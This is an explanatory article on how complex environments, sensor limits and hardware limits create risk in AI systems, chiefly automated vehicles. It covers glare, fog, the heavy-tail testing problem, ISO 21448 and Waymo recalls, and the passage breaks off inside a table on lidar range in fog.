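# Environmental Complexity, Sensor Limits and Hardware Limits as Sources of Risk in AI Systems

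## What counts as an environmental, sensor or hardware risk

Besides its software, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in the world depends on surroundings that resemble the ones its makers prepared it for, sensors that report those surroundings well enough, and a computer that calculates correctly and in time. Environmental, sensor and hardware risks are the dangers that arise when one of these conditions is not met. A car that fails to brake because low sun washes out its camera image is a typical case.

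Most such systems rely on a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input (an image, say) into an output ("vehicle, 80 metres ahead"). During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers over many rounds until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The finished model then computes outputs from new inputs, which is called inference. Steimers and Schneider (2022) point out in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that the two phases usually run on different machines, because training needs far more computing power than the small computer inside a robot or vehicle can supply. A defect in either machine can make the model's output wrong.

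### From situation to harm

The chain from the world to an injury has seven links: situation, sensor, data, model, computer, action and harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that has the low sun behind it. The situation is everything relevant to the case, including the sun, the road surface and the other traffic. The sensor is a camera, which turns light from the scene into data, a grid of pixel values. The model uses those values to compute whether something is in the lane and how far away it is. It can do this only as fast and as correctly as the computer carries out the multiplications. Control software then converts the answer into an action, a brake command. If the command comes too late or never comes, the harm is a collision.

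A shortfall early in the chain does not have to reach the end of it. A radar may pick up the vehicle that the camera lost, or the driver may brake. But small shortfalls can also add up, and for a car the sum is easy to work out. The distance d that the car needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. During the delay the car covers vt. Braking from v to zero then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term. (The formula assumes constant deceleration and a car that does not steer around the obstacle.) At 30 m/s and 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, braking alone takes 75 m. Half a second of delay adds 15 m and brings the total to 90 m.

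If the system detects the stopped vehicle at 90 m and the car begins braking half a second later, it just stops in time. If the computer needs another half second, only 60 m remain for braking, and the car hits the vehicle at 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h). Glare that hides the vehicle until it is 75 m away has the same effect, because the car travels 15 m in half a second. A wet road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s² is worse than either, raising the impact speed to 17.3 m/s (about 62 km/h) even with detection at 90 m and the original half-second delay. The road therefore affects the deceleration a, the sensor affects the distance available, and the computer affects the delay t. These categories overlap somewhat, since low sun is part of the environment but causes harm by impairing the camera.

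Steimers and Schneider, who work on occupational safety in Germany, give a factory example with the same structure. A model uses readings from a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light, to calculate how close a worker may safely come to a machine. The factory then speeds up the machine. The sensor still measures correctly and the model still computes what it learned in training, but the permitted distance is now too short. If the machine brakes at a constant rate, doubling its speed quadruples its braking distance.

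In a clinic, the chain of events leading to harm is slower. A nurse might photograph patients' retinas so that a model can grade the images for diabetic eye disease. If the room has too much daylight, the patients' pupils stay narrow and the photographs come out dark. A model trained on clear images may then grade a diseased eye as healthy. The patient goes home without a referral, and the resulting loss of sight may take years to appear. The margin is much harder to state here because there is no stopping distance to calculate.

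Most chatbots and software agents have no camera or radar. They still receive input through some channel and run on computers that can make errors or lag, so much of the chain applies to them too.

### Risk, and two lists of its sources

"Risk" has two meanings in international standards. The safety standards and Steimers and Schneider define it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the running example, the severity depends largely on the speed at impact. The probability depends on how often the car meets a stopped vehicle in low sun, how often the system then fails to brake in time, and how often the driver can still prevent the crash. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect may be good. A slow server that drives away some of a company's customers is a risk only in this second sense.

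Steimers and Schneider list eight sources of risk in AI systems. They treat three of them (fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control) as ethical. The other five affect whether the system works reliably: the "complexity of the intended task and usage environment", the system's hardware, how transparent and explainable the system is, how well it withstands attack, and how mature the technology is. They compiled their initial list from the research literature and existing work on quality assurance and certification. They added hardware after checking that list against recent fatal accidents, some of which originated in weak hardware.

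Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894:2023, a guide to AI risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), contains a similar list. The annex is for information only. Two of its seven entries are "complexity of environment" and "system hardware issues". The other five are machine learning itself, how much a system runs without a person, the difficulty of seeing into it and explaining its results, mistakes at any stage from design to retirement, and the immaturity of the technology.

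Fairness, privacy and security are missing because the guide treats them as things at risk, not as causes. Deussen (2022), one of the standard's editors, shows the two groups side by side in his slides, *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*. He also notes that the guide, which adopts the ISO 31000 approach in full, is guidance only, with no requirements or basis for certification, and that it concerns risks to the organisation. The two lists therefore cover slightly different things, even where their headings agree.

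Five headings in the two lists agree closely, including complexity of the environment and hardware. This agreement is weaker support for the category than it appears, because Steimers and Schneider checked their list against the current work of a group inside SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI that also prepared ISO/IEC 23894. Neither list gives frequencies, so an engineer can use them to decide where to look for trouble but not to judge how much to expect.

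Neither list has a heading for sensors. Steimers and Schneider cover them partly under the environment, where they want developers to understand where the input data come from, including the sensor technology. They also warn there about data drift, in which the data that reach the model in use no longer resemble the training data. One of their examples is a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage (a constant offset in its signal). Under hardware, they mention faults that disturb sensor signals. The nearest entries in Annex B are the collection of data, under machine learning, and electrical defects at the inputs of chips, under hardware. A technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) reissued as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469 : 2024*, also covers sensors under both drift and hardware faults, and uses the same example of a replacement sensor.

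This may be reasonable in lists that have to cover every kind of AI, including kinds with no sensors, but it leaves a gap. A camera may be unable to distinguish a dark vehicle from the glare around it even though the hardware has no fault and the scene isn't especially complex. Someone working through the headings one by one could easily miss this risk.

### Faults and performance insufficiencies

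Road-vehicle engineers have had to close that gap because their systems have depended on sensors from the start. They distinguish between faults and performance insufficiencies in components. A fault is a defect or disturbance that makes a component depart from its specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit that makes a component inadequate in some situations even though it has no fault.

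Separate standards cover malfunctions and performance limits in vehicles. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and explicitly excludes their "nominal performance", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers that performance under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and sets out a process for arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It starts from the premise that a vehicle can behave dangerously without any fault that ISO 26262 covers, for example because it fails to perceive its surroundings correctly or because an algorithm handles variations in sensor input poorly. Sensors are prominent throughout the standard, which has one subclause on the insufficiencies of sensors and actuators and another on how to verify sensing. Its examples include the optical properties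 of the windscreen in front of a camera.

The camera in the running example may meet every specification on its data sheet and have nothing to repair. Its lens is clean, its circuits work and each image arrives on time. But the sun is too bright for the sensor to record next to a dark vehicle, so the pixels in that part of the image turn white and the vehicle's outline disappears.

The same pair of explanations exists for every component in the chain:

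| Component | Fault | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A loose connector blanks the image | Low sun saturates the pixels around the stopped vehicle |
| Data link | A damaged cable drops images | Compression blurs small, distant objects |
| Model | A software error loads the wrong set of numbers | The detector misses too many obstacles in glare |
| Computer | A flipped bit in memory changes a result | The processor takes too long over each image |
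| Brakes | A valve sticks | Full braking is too weak for the distance left |

As the row for the computer shows, "hardware risk" covers both computers that make errors and computers that work correctly but are too slow or have too little memory for the model they should run. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) counts limited calculation performance as a performance insufficiency, along with the limited range of a radar and the limited force of a steering system.

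ISO 21448 separates performance insufficiencies from faults, although its introduction acknowledges that they could be read as systematic faults. Engineers call a failure systematic when it has a definite cause in the design and only a change to the design or its documentation can remove it. A camera with too little tolerance for glare seems to fit that description. The two are kept separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only departures from it, which leaves out cases where the intended function is itself inadequate. The remedies also differ. A self-test can catch a loose connector, and a second camera of the same type can take over from a failed one, but two working cameras facing the same sun will both miss the same vehicle.

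An insufficiency can exist in a car for years without consequence. It becomes dangerous when a triggering condition occurs, which is a feature of the situation that turns the insufficiency into unsafe behaviour. For the camera, that feature is low sun directly behind an obstacle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which proposes a method for analysing such errors in automated driving, describes this in two stages. The condition first makes one element, such as the object detector, produce a wrong output, which then contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. Definitions of a triggering condition vary. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) cites one that covers only conditions outside the vehicle, while ISO's can also include misuse that the maker should have foreseen. A driver's failure to watch the road counts under ISO's definition but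 apparently not under the narrower one.

According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular, because insufficiencies and triggering conditions cause hazardous behaviour, but the standard defines both by their contribution to it. This seems right as a criticism of the wording. In practice, it mostly means that nobody can judge a camera insufficient by looking at the camera alone. The same camera in a car that parks itself at 1 m/s, with the same brakes and the same half-second delay, needs to detect an obstacle only about 60 cm ahead.

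The type of risk also depends on the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker has specified that it should work, such as places, weather, speeds and users. If that domain includes clear winter afternoons, it includes low sun, and the blinded camera is a performance insufficiency. If the maker excludes low sun, the car has left its domain, and a system or person has to notice and respond. If nobody considered the sun when writing the requirements, ISO would call the gap an insufficiency of specification, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls incomplete requirements. Complex environments produce many such gaps. Steimers and Schneider observe that it is often impossible to define completely the boundaries of the environments in which people mostly use AI.

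Deliberate attacks fall outside the category, although they can look the same from inside the system. Mud on a traffic sign is an environmental problem, whereas stickers placed to make a model misread the sign are a security problem, and ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard. The cause determines the category because the effect does not always distinguish an attack from an environmental or hardware problem. Steimers and Schneider warn that hardware failures or ordinary input noise might shift a model's output noticeably, much as an attacker's carefully chosen changes do.

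## Why varied environments exceed specifications, training data and tests

Testing a driving system in every situation it might meet soon becomes impractical, even with a crude description of those situations. Suppose that twelve factors matter, including the height of the sun, its direction, the rain, the road surface and the colour of the vehicle ahead, and that five values are enough to describe each. The number of combinations is

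5¹² = 244,140,625

If an environment varies in twelve factors and each can take five values, there are about 244 million combinations. A simulator that runs one combination per second would take nearly eight years to run them all. Adding a thirteenth factor with five values would increase that to almost 39 years.

A thousand simulators running in parallel would finish the twelve-factor list in about three days, and many of the combinations could be skipped because they cannot occur or make no difference. But the list leaves a lot out. The sun's height varies continuously, so a car that copes at two of the five chosen heights may still fail somewhere between them. Driving is also a sequence of situations, and what the car does in one affects how it enters the next. Testing all of the roughly 60 million billion ordered pairs would take the same simulators 1.9 million years. People also have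 to choose the twelve factors, and if they overlook standing water, none of the 244 million runs will include a flooded road.

Specifications for complex environments have gaps because, as Steimers and Schneider explain, the state space (the set of all situations the environment can present) is too large to analyse accurately and completely, and it keeps growing as the environment changes. They expect even a model that generalises very well to respond wrongly to some situations.

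### Training data as an implicit specification

In conventional software, developers interpret a specification and write code to match, and a reviewer can look for missing cases by reading both. A team that trains a model instead expresses much of the specification through its choice of examples. For instance, a model learns to recognise a person from images that people have labelled, rather than from a written definition. If those images lack some kind of person, a reviewer cannot find the omission by reading the specification or the code.

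Steimers and Schneider give the example of a model that finds people in photographs on social networks. If a company reuses it in an assistance system on a factory floor, the model may not recognise workers in protective equipment, because its training data contained none. The new task also requires higher precision, since missing a worker is more serious than missing a person in a holiday photograph.

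They ask for training data that are complete, diverse and representative. These aims conflict when dangerous situations are rare. If a situation appears in one of every 100,000 images from ordinary driving, a representative set of a million images contains about ten examples of it. The team can add a thousand more, but then the set no longer reflects how often the situation occurs on the road, and the model may detect it where it isn't present.

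### Data drift and concept drift

Even a good set of examples describes the world as it was when someone collected them. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can come about in two ways. Let x be the input and y the correct output. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes which output is correct for it. Data drift is a change in p(x). Besides the replacement sensor, Steimers and Schneider mention the seasons, unfamiliar lighting and operators who enter something unforeseen. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), as in their example of the factory that speeds up its machine.

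The replaced sensor involves more than data drift, because its offset gives the same reading a different meaning and so also changes p(y | x). Researchers also use the terms inconsistently, as Steimers and Schneider acknowledge.

The distinction still matters for detecting drift. A monitor can detect many changes in the inputs without labeled data, for example by tracking the average brightness of images. It would miss the change when the factory speeds up its machine, because the sensor readings look the same as before. To catch that change, someone has to record outcomes such as near misses, or give the system the machine's speed as an input. Retraining can correct for either kind of drift if the team has new labeled data and time to use it.

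### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that simply driving the vehicles and fixing each failure might not be enough if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, rare kinds of event together make up a substantial share of the total.

When a system faces many types of rare hazard, fixing them one at a time reduces the total risk slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 types and each occurs once per 100 million km, so that together they produce one hazardous event every 100,000 km. If engineers find and fix one type, the average distance between events rises to only about 100,100 km. To make the events ten times rarer, they have to fix 900 types.

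A large fleet can do that. Suppose, generously, that engineers recognise each type the first time it occurs and repair it perfectly. A type that occurs on average once every T km has a probability of e^(−D/T) of not having appeared after D km of driving. After 100 million km, 37% of the 1,000 types are still waiting, and after 274 million km only 6.5% are. But the same starting rate of one event per 100,000 km could also come from 100,000 types that each occur once per 10 billion km, and then the cycle achieves almost nothing:

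| Distance driven | Distance between events, 1,000 types | Distance between events, 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 km | 100,000 km |
| 100 million km | 272,000 km | 101,000 km |
| 274 million km | 1.5 million km | 103,000 km |
| 1 billion km | over 2 billion km | 111,000 km |

A developer at the start of testing cannot tell which column applies, since both begin with the same event rate. The developer can tell later by checking whether the same failures recur. If nearly every failure is new, most of the rare failure types have not yet appeared.

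There are probably many rare types of situation, because ordinary features become rare in combination. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Each feature of that scene is ordinary by itself. If six such features each appeared independently in one encounter in 20, all six would appear together in one encounter in 64 million.

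### More data, larger models and generated scenarios

The calculation assumes that each repair helps with only one type of hazard. Those who expect scale to solve the problem reject this assumption, arguing that a model that has learned to recognise children in many kinds of clothes and light does not need an example of every combination. If the 100,000 types belong to 1,000 families and one repair covers a whole family, a fleet progresses as fast as it would with 1,000 types. They expect more data and larger models to make the families bigger.

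The main evidence for this view comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In October 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million each week. By May 2026 the company had data from 170 million driverless miles and was providing over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of those miles found that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The company has an interest in that figure, and most of the miles behind it were ordinary ones. Still, this result would be hard to explain if rare situations were as dangerous to pedestrians as the pessimistic column might suggest. Either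 there are fewer types of rare situation, or fixes for one type carry over to others, or most of the remaining surprises end without anyone being hit.

Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are hard to learn from because so few of the data contain them. A simulator can produce such an event in one run out of a hundred instead of one out of a million, which gives the model 10,000 times as many examples for the same number of runs. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, consider it impractical to validate a driving function by real mileage alone, but they also point out that realistic sensor models are complex to build and need a great deal of computing. A simulator also can't generate conditions its designers left out, such as standing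 water, so it can have the same kind of gap as a list of twelve factors.

Adding training data also brings diminishing returns. Suppose the frequency of the nth most common type of situation is proportional to 1/n². Then the share of driving made up of types absent from the training data is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Reducing that share tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. If the frequency falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^1.5, the same reduction takes a thousand times as much.

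Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* presents a more formal argument of this kind. It uses a simplified model in which, as in driving, several responses to a situation can be right and the difficult situations are rare. Mobileye only conjectures that deep networks scale even worse than its analysis suggests. It also sells driving technology, so it has a stake in which approach customers believe in.

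### School buses, floods and roadworks

One of Waymo's recalls involved cars that failed to wait for stopped school buses. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other traffic has to wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Police issued 12 citations for similar behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. No collisions occurred.

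In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. Its software includes features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features did not cause the problem until a software release of 20 August, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way and moved it.

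The predictions that one part of the software passed to another had changed, much as if someone had replaced a sensor, while the children, the buses and the law stayed the same. The calculation with 1,000 hazards does not cover this kind of failure, because it assumes that the number of hazard types can only fall, and here a release presumably meant as an improvement added one.

It was also rare enough to be missed by ordinary testing. The fleet drove 2 million miles a week, so the 12 citations amount to about one per 2 million km. The true rate was probably higher, because citations must miss some events. If they had covered every event, a test fleet driving 100,000 km before the release would have had only a 5% chance of encountering one. The deployed fleet encountered one within days. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and updated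 every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

That speed is an advantage of a large fleet, but the repair may not have been sufficient. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, because most of the incidents reported during its first investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents show that the update did not fully remove the cause Waymo identified, or that there were other causes. The fact that they were the majority does not prove that the update failed, because the faulty release was on the road for only about two months before the repair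 and the period afterwards was longer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, is investigating a later incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped for the bus, but a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to the system's question. Koopman considers remote assistance unexpectedly important in handling rare cases and wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. The Austin case supports at least the second point.

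On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Its sensing worked, but its response was inadequate. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the flaw had probably been present through years of driving before a storm revealed it.

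While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several of the company's cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the city. Blocking a street is still a failure, though a much better outcome than losing control in deep water.

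Another recall came in July 2026, after Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the hazard as driving at speed in such a zone.

School buses, floods and roadworks are rare per kilometre, but any experienced driver could have named them in advance. A more imaginative specification would not have been enough, because the difficulty was in making the right response hold across the variations of each situation and through successive releases. This is partly good news for advocates of scale, since there may be fewer truly unknown types of situation than in the pessimistic column. It also means that the optimistic column is too optimistic, because it is based on perfect repairs.

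### Software agents on varied desktops

A software agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the pointer faces as much variation as a machine that uses a camera outdoors. The operating system, language, screen size, colour theme, installed programs and their versions all affect what the agent sees. A notification may cover the button it needs. Files that someone else left in a folder may change which action is correct.

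Both kinds of drift occur here too. After an update moves a menu, the agent receives images unlike those in its training data. If an update makes a button send a message instead of saving a draft, but doesn't change how the button looks, the image is still familiar but the old response is wrong.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that performs each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step task in 67% of attempts and a 50-step task in 36%. This calculation ignores recovery, and a good agent can often undo a wrong click. OSWorld 2.0, a June 2026 benchmark for computer-using agents, can sample only a small part of the possible desktops, as any benchmark must. A high score on it would be weaker evidence that an agent can handle an accountant's ten-year-old customised spreadsheet than that it can handle the programs in the test.

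### Searching for triggering conditions

Since nobody can test every situation, developers can look for the conditions most likely to expose a weakness. The simplest way is to start from a situation the system handles and change one factor at a time. If there are twelve factors with five possible values each, this means testing 48 variations of the starting point.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues analysed on paper how weather could affect a small robot vehicle with four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light). They started with a dry one-way road in clear weather, with a fixed object at the end. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² during that second and braking of at least 5 m/s², their formula gives a safe distance of 40 m. They then considered bad weather. Heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range so that the robot detects the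 object too late. In heavy fog, the lidars might register the droplets as objects and trigger the emergency brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain lengthens the braking distance. If it halves the available braking, the robot needs 65 m, but it still doesn't respond until it is 40 m away unless it has been designed to adjust the formula.

Tests that change one condition at a time miss hazards that need two conditions at once. If there are twelve factors with five values each, a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. The factors form 66 pairs, which makes 1,650 combinations of two values, but each test covers 66 of them. These tests will still miss many hazards that depend on three or more conditions, such as low sun, a dark vehicle and a wet road together.

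Engineers can also use their knowledge of how sensors work to identify conditions that impair perception. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) started with two ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts and their relationships. One contains things in the environment, with properties such as colour, material and shape. The other contains the stages of perception, from receiving light or laser pulses to classifying an object. The team paired each property with each stage, assumed the property's worst plausible value and judged how badly it would affect that stage. They then ranked the conditions by how likely and how critical they were.

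The test vehicle was an automated road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. From seven sources, including pedestrians, leaves, rain and light, the team derived 87 triggering conditions and tried 20 of them on a campus road. Fifteen caused unexpected behaviour:

| Result | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver had to prevent a collision | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
| Wrong classification led to risky behaviour | 6 | Strong low sun behind a pedestrian |
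| The vehicle hesitated to brake for a pedestrian | 5 | A pedestrian sitting by the road |
| Unintended behaviour without danger | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person |

In low sun, the camera did not recognise the pedestrian. The lidar detected something, but the vehicle treated it as a fixed obstacle and steered around it instead of stopping to wait, which is dangerous if the person starts to walk.

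Eight dangerous results out of 20 show that reasoning from physical principles can find real weaknesses with very few tests. They do not give a failure rate, because Xing and colleagues selected typical conditions from a list built on worst cases, and their sweeper did not combine the data from its camera and lidars. The method cannot find a condition whose elements are missing from the ontologies, and it does not specify how strong the sun or how heavy the rain must be.

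Searching recorded data can reveal some causes of perception problems that experts had not considered. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of suspected causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each. An algorithm fills in the tables from real driving data. Statistical tests then pick out scenes for experts to examine for new causes. The experts add any they find to the network and test again.

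*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) applied the approach to lidar-based vehicle detection. The initial network linked missed vehicles to factors such as occlusion, reflections and weather. The search added traffic density as a triggering condition. It also found some unusual scenes, including cars loaded on a trailer, and labeling errors, so a person still has to decide which findings are real.

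Unlike ontologies, data searches can reveal something no expert suspected, but they miss anything that was not recorded. Adee lists rare events among their limitations. He distinguishes chance and incomplete knowledge from complete ignorance of a possibility, which he calls ontological uncertainty, and says developers of highly automated vehicles can never entirely rule it out. It is therefore worth doing both searches, although neither can show that the list is complete.

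### Narrowing the task

Developers can also reduce the number of situations the system has to handle. If conditions of use fix four of the twelve factors at a single value each, 390,625 combinations remain, and one simulator can run them in four and a half days.

Developers can sometimes avoid a difficult recognition task by rewording the requirement. Steimers and Schneider consider a robot arm that works beside people and must not reach for them. People are hard to recognise because they vary so much in shape, posture and clothing. But if the arm may grip only certain workpieces, developers can specify those objects completely, and the arm will not grip a person because people are not on the list. This removes one hazard without requiring a model to recognise every possible person, though the arm can still hit someone's hand while moving to a permitted workpiece. Steimers and Schneider also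 advise developers of safety-related systems to check whether they need machine learning at all.

The same approach works for software agents. A company can give its agent a fixed virtual desktop with pinned program versions, or let it call a program's functions directly instead of looking for buttons on the screen. Waymo's interim flood remedy also narrowed the task by keeping cars away from faster roads where flooding was more likely.

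Restricting a system to fewer operating conditions is harder when the company doesn't control the environment. A factory can choose which workpieces reach its robot, but a robotaxi company has to predict when a storm will flood a street or recognise the flooding in time, and passengers lose the service when they may need it most. Each exclusion also makes the product less useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to add conditions back before testing the system in them.

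## How sensors lose information

A car's sensors can produce poor data even on a road well inside its operational design domain. Sensors convert light or radio waves into numbers, which always hold less information than the scene. Some of these losses do little harm because software can undo them. A good enough program can in principle tell a road with a stopped vehicle from the same road without one, as long as the two scenes produce different numbers. But if the numbers are the same, or differ by less than the random noise, even a very large model cannot reliably distinguish them.

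### Cameras in low sun

A camera lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels. Photons that strike a pixel during the exposure release electrons, which the pixel stores until the camera reads it out. A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, say 10,000, and once it is full, or saturated, more light does not change its reading. Photons also arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies by about √N between otherwise identical images. Better electronics cannot remove this variation, called photon noise.

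In the running example, the low sun is behind the stopped vehicle. Suppose the sunlit haze around the vehicle has a brightness L_b of 5,000 candela per square metre and its shaded rear has a brightness L_v of 500. The contrast between them is

C = (L_b − L_v) / (L_b + L_v) = 82%

The sun adds veiling glare, which is stray light that lands on the wrong pixels. This light reflects between the lens and the image sensor, and scatters at lens surfaces and the edges of the aperture (*Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, 2026). If the glare adds 45,000 to both of the brightnesses being compared, the contrast between them drops below 5%.

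Low contrast alone does not hide the vehicle, because the two brightnesses still differ by 4,500. The exposure and the amount of glare determine what is left of that difference in the data:

| Electrons per pixel | Background | Vehicle | Difference | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 to 32 |
| Glare, same exposure | 10,000 | 9,100 | 900 | about 100 |
| Glare, exposure doubled | 10,000 (full) | 10,000 (full) | 0 | none |
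| 100 times the glare, exposure cut to fit | 10,000 | 9,990 | 10 | about 100 |

At the original exposure, software can still find the vehicle. Glare is proportional to the light that causes it, so a program with a good model of the lens can estimate the glare and subtract it, although the extra noise remains. When the exposure doubles, both pixels saturate and record the same maximum value, so subtraction can't recover the difference between them. Automatic exposure may well produce the longer exposure, because it often follows the average brightness of the image, and most of the frame may be dark road.

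High-dynamic-range cameras avoid this problem by combining short and long exposures. The test car in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) carried two, which recorded brightness in 12 bits, or 4,096 steps. Such cameras don't help much with pixels very close to the sun's image, which the last row of the table describes. A car 90 m away covers about 100 pixels in a wide-angle camera with 1,280 columns. Averaging over those pixels reduces the noise to about 10, which is as large as the difference.

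Removing glare from real images also takes more than subtraction. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies simple lenses that both blur and scatter light. A program retrained to correct blur alone failed when glare was present, and adding a dehazing program after it produced inconsistent artefacts. The paper's own program corrects both together and restores a clean image. But any program has to fill saturated pixels with a plausible guess, and wrongly showing an empty road there would be worse than leaving a white patch.

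In March 2026 NHTSA widened an investigation to 3.2 million Tesla cars with the Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). The agency is concerned that the camera-based system does not detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impair its view. It had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal. In many of the crashes it reviewed, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The reports don't show whether the vehicle was missing from the camera images or the model overlooked it.

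### Cameras at night and in fog

At night, photon noise becomes the main problem. A dark vehicle beyond the headlights might yield 25 electrons per pixel with a noise of 5, or 20% of the signal. Quadrupling the exposure yields 100 electrons and reduces the noise to 10% of the signal, but increases motion blur. If the car carrying the camera pitches at 20° per second over a bump, a 10 ms exposure smears the image by 0.2°, which is 31 cm at a distance of 90 m. A 40 ms exposure smears it by 1.3 m, most of the height of a car. Software can sharpen a blurred image if it can estimate the movement, but sharpening amplifies the noise that the longer exposure was meant to reduce.

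Fog affects a camera much as glare does. It removes some of the light coming from an object and adds light of its own. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset, use the standard formula for the brightness of a pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−αd)

J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance. The extinction coefficient α is the rate at which fog weakens light per metre. Meteorological visibility V is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast, so V = ln 20/α, or roughly 3/α. With α = 0.02 per metre, visibility is 150 m, and a vehicle at 75 m keeps 22% of its contrast. Dehazing software can stretch the remaining contrast back to full range, but it also amplifies the noise. Detectors that Panwar and colleagues trained directly on foggy images did better than detectors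 given dehazed images.

### Lidar in fog

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. In clear air, the echo from a large object weakens with the square of the distance R. Fog weakens the light further on the way out and again on the way back, so the fraction that survives both trips is

T = exp(−2αR)

In fog with an extinction coefficient (α) of 0.02 per metre, about 5% of a lidar's light survives the trip to a target 75 m away and back. That is half the visibility distance of 150 m, because the lidar's light crosses the fog twice.

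Suppose a lidar can just detect a certain dark object at 200 m in clear air. Setting the two effects together gives its reach in fog:

| Visibility | α (per metre) | Light surviving to 75 m and back | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.02 | 5% | 60 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 1.1% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.012% | 31 m |
| 29 m | 0.104 | under 0.0001% | 22 m |

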